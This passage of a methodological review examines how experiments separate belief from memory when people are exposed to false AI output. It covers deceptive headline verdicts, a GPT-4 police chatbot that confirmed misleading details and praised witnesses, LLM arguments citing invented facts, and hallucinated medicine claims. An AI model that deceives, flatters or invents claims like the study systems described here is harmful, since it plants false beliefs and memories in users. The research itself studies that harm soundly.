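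Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, used this logic to study how people can mistake familiarity for fame. In their second experiment, 40 students read aloud a list of 40 names of unknown people, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half of the students only read the names. The other half also listened to a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever they heard three odd numbers in a row. The researchers then told the students that nobody on the list was famous, and asked them which names on a new list were famous. The new list mixed 30 of the names they had read with 30 new names of unknown people and 60 names of moderately famous people.

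| Unknown names that students called famous | New names | Names they had read |
|---|---|---|
| Students who only read | 31% | 19% |
| Students who also listened for digits | 17% | 27% |

Students who had only read the names could often remember seeing a name on the list and so reject it as not famous. The distracted students were more likely to call a name famous if they had read it. They can't have done so to please the researchers or because they remembered the list, since either would have led them to say "not famous". The name must have felt familiar without reminding them where they had seen it.

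A later memory test supports this explanation. Students who had only read the names recognised 63% of them, compared with 30% for the distracted students. Jacoby and colleagues used these figures to estimate how often students called a name famous when they didn't recognise it from the list. For names they had read, the estimates are 0.19/0.37 = 51% without distraction and 0.27/0.70 = 39% with it. The estimates for new names are 31% and 19%, so reading a name added 20 points in both groups. Distraction seems to have left the names just as familiar but made students less able to reject them by remembering the list. The estimates are rough, because only 15 students in each group took the memory test.

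In a third experiment, 32 students read the names with full attention, and then half of the students listened for digits while judging which names were famous. The distracted students judged 28% of the names they had read to be famous, compared with 14% of the new names. For the undistracted students, the figures were 13% and 18%. Apparently, people can store the information they need to reject a name but be too distracted to use it.

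The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers excluded 11 other students who did badly on the listening task, more than a third of those they tested with the distraction. These students had judged the names much as undistracted students did. Jacoby failed the task himself because he couldn't stop trying to recognise the names.

With AI answers, the method would detect Marta, who thinks the figure came from the leaflet. It would miss Ruth, because the instruction removes her false belief before the researcher can measure it. If readers give the assistant's figure no more often than the control group does, nobody may ever have believed the claim, or everybody may have believed it and remembered where it came from.

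The opposition method is still useful for a different purpose, estimating how many people wouldn't connect a warning about an assistant's answers with their own beliefs. Suppose the company behind the assistant announces that its answers about medicines were unreliable. Ruth can discard the ten-minute figure, but Marta won't realise that the announcement concerns anything she believes.

### Which checks to use first

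The table starts with the cheapest check and ends with the most expensive.

| Check | Cost | Explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about what follows from the claim | One extra question | Word-for-word repetition | A reading test that requires some reasoning |
| Appeal or payment for accuracy | Nothing for an appeal, a few dollars per person for payment | Answers given without much care for the truth, and reading tests if people accept the leaflet as the standard | Best guesses, unless "don't know" also pays |
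| Opposition method | A separate group of participants | Recall of the assistant's answer, and compliance | Any belief that the instruction itself removed |
| Same question twice | A second contact with each participant | Random guessing | Misreading the question in the same way both times |
| Choice with a cost | Money, and a task that penalises both kinds of mistake | Answers that people would not act on | Extra caution because money is at stake |
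| Disguised follow-up after weeks | A second survey, lost participants and a delayed correction | Reading tests, anchoring and most demand effects | Best guesses, and beliefs that have faded |

For a study with little money, the first two checks are a sensible minimum, as long as the researcher states that the leaflet is the standard for what is correct. If the budget allows only one of the expensive checks, the disguised follow-up is probably the best choice, because participants who mistake the question for a reading test can inflate an estimate more than anything else considered here. The follow-up can also repeat the original question, which shows how stable people's answers are at no extra cost. The opposition method needs separate participants, because once people have been told that the assistant was wrong about everything, their responses can no longer show what its answer led them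 to believe.

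## What have experiments with AI systems measured, recall or belief?

Most experiments on false or persuasive AI output have measured either belief or memory, and very few have measured both in the same people. In some, participants judge whether a statement is true, which measures belief. In others, they report what they saw in a film or read in an article, so a false answer may be a mistake about where a claim came from rather than about the world. In the experiment that comes closest to separating the two, people chose a medicine after an AI had told them something false about it.

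### Experiments that ask what is true

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans about true and false news headlines. Each participant read 20 headlines and answered "Do you think the statement in the grey box is true or false?" on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave its verdict, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and participants could revise their rating. About half saw only the verdict, while the rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT.

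One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In the deceptive version, the AI called the headline true and said the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour.

The words "do you think" make this a question about what is true, and Owen is unlikely to mistake it for a reading test. Participants could still see the AI's verdict when they revised their ratings, so the result doesn't depend on how well they remembered it. But they could have copied the verdict without believing it.

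Ratings of false headlines were 0.71 points higher with a wrong verdict on its own, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Everyone in the experiment received a verdict from the AI, and the analysis appears to compare people who got a wrong one with people who got a correct one. This comparison can give a larger figure than the change a wrong verdict causes. For example, if readers first rated a false headline at 2.6, and a wrong verdict raised this to 2.9 while a correct verdict lowered it to 2.2, the gap would be 0.7 points, although the wrong verdict raised ratings by only 0.3. The relevant figure would be 0.7 if people would otherwise have used an honest AI, but 0.3 if they would have used no AI.

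Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The rating scale may account for part of this difference. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move up three points if the AI calls it true, but down only one if the AI calls it false. If most people's initial ratings lean toward the correct answer, a deceptive AI has more room to change them. The measure also ignores direction, so a participant who reacts against the AI counts as much as one who follows it.

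Other features of the task could have pushed the results either way. The slider started at the participant's earlier rating, so people who didn't bother to move it would have made the AI look less persuasive. But asking people to revise a rating right after they see the AI's verdict suggests that they might need to change it. After the experiment, the researchers described it to participants as a collaboration with an AI system. Participants who already saw it that way might have followed the AI for the purposes of the study, much as a juror can accept something for the purposes of a trial.

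The best evidence that people did more than copy the AI's verdict comes from explanations that would not support the verdict even if every word were true. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), participants rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when the AI called them true and gave such an illogical explanation than when it called them true and gave a logical one. People who only copied the verdict should have given the same rating in both cases, so at least some participants apparently thought about the reasons and found them unconvincing.

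The difference is about as large as the average benefit of adding an explanation. But it rests on only 28 deceptive explanations, which may have differed in other ways. The analysis also treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person gave 20 of them, so the published p-values are probably too small.

Participants who trusted the AI more were also more influenced by its bare verdicts. This fits Ruth's reasoning ("the AI said so, so it is probably true"), but the researchers measured trust after the task, so being persuaded may have led participants to report more trust.

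(The earlier version gives a total of 1,192 participants because it included a second group who rated trivia. One passage of the published paper still gives 23,840 ratings, which is the number for both groups. The 589 people who rated headlines gave 11,780.)

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a deceptive AI changed what people endorsed. It can't show how long the change lasted, because participants gave their second rating immediately and learned before leaving that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, described earlier, also measured belief before and after contact with an AI. In both experiments, people may have answered as they thought they should.

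Researchers can also measure belief by asking participants whether the AI's statement is accurate. A participant might, for example, compare an AI's description of a picture with the picture. In the painkiller study, the question would be "The assistant said ten minutes. Is that correct?" Owen would say no, however well he remembered the assistant's answer, so his recall wouldn't be mistaken for belief.

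The drawback is that the question also alerts people to a possible error. Samir, for instance, might reject the figure because he assumes a researcher wouldn't ask about a correct one. Such tasks are good for studying how well people detect errors when looking for them, but probably underestimate how many errors people accept when they aren't looking. Without a control group, the resulting counts also include people like Helen.

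### Experiments that ask what people saw or read

The experiments on false memories come from research on eyewitness memory, and Elizabeth Loftus worked on both of the main ones. For the first, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop and randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. One group had no interview, and another filled in an online form with 25 questions, five of them misleading. The third answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The fourth talked to a chatbot that ran on the language model GPT-4 and also commented on their answers. The researchers introduced both as police chatbots.

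One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. If a participant said there had been a camera, the GPT-4 chatbot confirmed the answer, mentioned the car again and praised the participant's attention to detail.

After a short break, everyone answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Any answer above the midpoint counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the participants answered the same questions again.

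| Group | False details reported on the same day | False details reported a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are the share of the five false details that the average participant reported, although the paper sometimes describes them as percentages of users. The figure of 36.4% for the GPT-4 chatbot means that participants who talked to it reported an average of 1.82 of the five details, not that 36.4% of them were misled.

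The control group reported 10.8% without any interview, so the GPT-4 chatbot's effect on the first day was 25.6 percentage points. Much of this effect doesn't require an AI. The misleading questions had an effect of 10.8 points when asked in an online form, and putting them into a scripted chat added about five more, a difference that chance could easily produce. The GPT-4 chatbot's comments added roughly another ten, a statistically significant difference.

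Chan and colleagues emphasise that the number of false memories in the GPT-4 group stayed the same for a week, but the control group's number nearly doubled. The difference between the groups fell from 25.6 points to 16.4, so the effect shrank by more than a third relative to what people would have reported anyway. After a week, the GPT-4 group no longer differed significantly from the people who filled in the form or used the scripted chatbot.

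Chan and colleagues suggest that source-monitoring errors led people who had never been interviewed to start remembering a car. The test itself may have introduced the idea of a car, because the control group had also read the question "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on the first day. A week later, the idea could have seemed familiar for that reason alone. Adding a second control group that answers the questions only once, a week after the film, would test this explanation.

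The question asks what the participant saw, so people who remember the car only from the chatbot should answer no. But the test would miss a false belief if someone honestly answered no and still believed the robbers had a car, because a police chatbot seemed to know about it.

The measure could also count people who don't have a false memory. In one conversation that Chan and colleagues describe, a participant told the chatbot that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. The reply may have created a false memory, or the participant may still have had no memory of a tattoo and trusted the records more. The second is a serious possibility because many of Polczyk's students in Kraków could name the true colour of the car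 after giving the false one.

It would have helped to also ask participants what the chatbot had said about a tattoo and, separately, whether they thought, on balance, that one of the robbers really had one.

The confidence results don't settle whether people were only deferring to the chatbot. People who only defer should be less sure, but the averages partly reflect how common false memories were. Average confidence in false memories was 1.02 in the GPT-4 group and 0.475 in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 3. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average below 1 is possible only if cases without a false memory were counted as zeros. If everyone with a false memory scored 2, and half of one group and a quarter of the other had such memories, the averages would be 1.0 and 0.5, even though the people who had them were equally sure in both groups.

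Chan and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong words before a memory test, and 77% of those words appeared as errors in the test. A word on a list is neither true nor false, so a result like this measures only memory.

The second experiment used texts instead of films. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and then assigned them to one of five conditions: reading an honest or a misleading AI summary of it, discussing it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, or doing neither. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the procedure in more detail. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. Participants then said whether each of 15 points had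 appeared in the original article, answering yes, no or unsure, and rated their confidence. Ten of the points were real and five were misinformation.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false points and the fewest real ones. The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. The paper's abstract says it increased false memories, but according to Hedrih the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each condition had only 36 people, and they took the test immediately.

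Asking whether a point was in the article tests memory of a source, and that source is the article rather than the AI. Suppose the misleading chatbot adds that most British shops have stopped reporting thefts to the police. One reader wrongly thinks the article said so but doesn't believe it, because she works in a shop that reports every theft. Another reader correctly answers that the article didn't say it, but he remembers the chatbot saying it and believes it. The test counts the first reader as misled and the second as accurate, while a study of induced false beliefs should do the opposite.

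The researchers nevertheless conclude, in a passage Hedrih quotes, that the results point to "a worrying capacity for language models to introduce false beliefs in their users". This is an inference from the memory test, and its strength depends on how much readers trusted the article. It may well be true, because many people who think they read something in an apparently reliable article will believe it.

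Losing correct memories could matter as much as forming false ones. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recognised fewer real points, and Hedrih reports that they were also less confident in what they recalled than people in the other AI conditions. A count of induced false beliefs would miss this harm.

### Changing an opinion while doubting the details

Some experiments measure what people think about an issue after reading deceptive arguments. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, collected 3,360 arguments from four families of language models and sorted the tricks in them into eight types, such as manipulating information, exploiting uncertainty and misusing authority. For example, a model arguing that teenagers should be allowed to use emotional AI companions without restrictions cited safety protocols that didn't exist. The researchers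 measured how far such messages changed the attitudes of 602 people, using an index that combines the direction and size of the change.

Participants changed their attitudes more when a message opposed their original view, especially when it manipulated information or exploited uncertainty. Some of this difference is expected whatever the message says, because people who already agree with it have less room to move towards it. People who give an extreme answer the first time also tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

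In a smaller but more relevant study, ten people said what they were thinking as they read. They were often persuaded by the overall story while distrusting particular details. For example, someone might doubt a statistic but still be persuaded about the general trend.

An attitude score would correctly count this person as persuaded, even though she doesn't believe the false statistic. A reader could also believe that an invented safety protocol exists and still think teenagers shouldn't have AI companions. Attitude scores therefore can't show how many people believed the false claims in a message, just as the quiz at Yale couldn't show how many students had changed their opinions. Only ten people thought aloud, which is too few to estimate how common either reaction is.

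The right thing to measure depends on the harm being studied. If the worry is that deceptive AI changes votes or policies, it is people's attitudes, whether or not they believe the details. With a false figure about a medicine, researchers need to measure belief in the figure itself, because people act on it.

### A medicine choice that measures both

*When Hallucinations Travel* (2026) separates several things that other experiments combine. In two studies, participants read standard information about medicines, received a reply from an AI, and chose a medicine. The reply contained false claims of varying severity, which the paper calls hallucinations, the usual word for falsehoods a language model makes up.

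The first study measured what 295 people understood, what they gave weight to, and whether they knew where a claim had come from. Stronger hallucinations changed how participants thought a risk worked, and how they weighed how quickly a medicine starts to work against how long it lasts. They also made participants more confused about sources, most of all when the AI had invented a causal mechanism.

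These results match the distinctions in the painkiller example quite closely. A changed understanding of the risk is evidence of belief, although weaker evidence if participants thought they were supposed to answer from the AI's reply. The weight they gave to speed is evidence that they used what they had read. Source confusion is a failure of source memory. By measuring all three, a researcher can tell whether a more misleading answer changes what people think, what they remember about its origin, or both, as it did here.

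This combination matters because of the rule, discussed earlier, that counts a false belief only if the participant names the AI as its source. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of readers believe a mild hallucination and 20% believe a severe one. If 20% of those who believe the mild one lose track of its source, the rule counts 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of readers. If 60% of those who believe the severe one lose track of its source, the rule counts 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% again. The two hallucinations would look equally harmful, although the severe one misled twice as many people. The experiment gives a reason to expect the rule to understate the harm of stronger hallucinations, since they produced more source confusion.

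It makes sense that an invented mechanism would be especially hard to trace. A reader would probably know that she got a bare figure such as "ten minutes" from a source, but an explanation of why a pill works quickly, perhaps because its coating dissolves at once, can feel like something she worked out herself. The source-monitoring framework would predict this confusion, because the memory of following an explanation resembles the memory of thinking one up. Danry and colleagues found that explanations also make false verdicts more convincing, so an explanation in an AI's answer may both increase belief and obscure its source.

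In the second study, 242 people spoke aloud while they made their decision. Stronger hallucinations led them to use more of the AI's false content in their reasoning, to evaluate it less critically and to rely less on the original information. When they later recalled the interaction, they also reasoned less about where the claims had come from.

Listening to people decide has an advantage over asking them "How fast does it work?", which they could mistake for a reading test. A participant who says "I'll take this one, because it starts working sooner" has used the claim to make a choice, which takes more than repeating it. Owen might instead mention the claim only to dismiss it ("it says ten minutes, but that can't be right"). A researcher who counted every mention would treat the two alike, so it helps that the study also looked at critical evaluation.

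Still, as in the example of Owen and the dental appointment, someone who privately doubted the AI's reply could have used it because the task seemed to require it. The effects on what people later passed on and what they said in looking back on the task were more limited than the effects on the decision itself, which fits this possibility. If participants had simply come to believe the false claims, one might expect the claims to be just as prominent in what they passed on.

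Alternatively, people may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they use themselves, or they may have remembered the decision but forgotten the reason for it. A truth question in a disguised follow-up could help distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing stronger hallucinations with weaker ones may also understate the total harm. If even the weaker version misled some people, the difference between the two is smaller than the full effect of the stronger one. This limitation doesn't matter when comparing two AI systems or two versions of an answer.

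### How many separate recall from belief?

The table adds two experiments from earlier in this account, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* and *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. The second recorded both how people's beliefs changed and which side they thought the AI had taken. The table excludes experiments on memory for AI authorship, such as those with trivia websites and co-written ideas, because they didn't try to change anyone's beliefs.

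| Experiment | What the main result is based on | Main comparison | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Ratings of whether a headline is true | Deceptive against honest feedback, with ratings before and after | Belief, immediately after reading |
| *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* | Belief in a conspiracy theory | The same people before the conversation | Belief |
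| Chan and colleagues | Whether people saw a detail in a film | A group with no interview | Memory of an event, on the same day and a week later |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Whether a point was in an article | A group with no AI, and groups with an honest AI | Memory of what another source said |
| Yeo and colleagues | Attitude to a social issue | The same people before the message | Opinion, but not belief in the false details |
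| *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* | Change in belief, and which side people thought the AI had taken | Trials where people read the AI's side correctly or wrongly | Belief, and understanding of the AI's answer |
| *When Hallucinations Travel* | Understanding, use in a medicine choice, and source confusion | Stronger against weaker hallucinations | Belief, use and source memory |

In these main results, only one of the seven experiments, *When Hallucinations Travel*, separates what people remember about the source of a false claim from what they think of the claim. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* comes closest of the other six because it checks what people thought the AI was saying, but people can know which side an AI took without remembering a particular claim. Of the remaining five, two measure belief, two measure memory, and one measures opinion. Only Chan and colleagues' main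 results include answers given a week later, and those answers are about what people saw.
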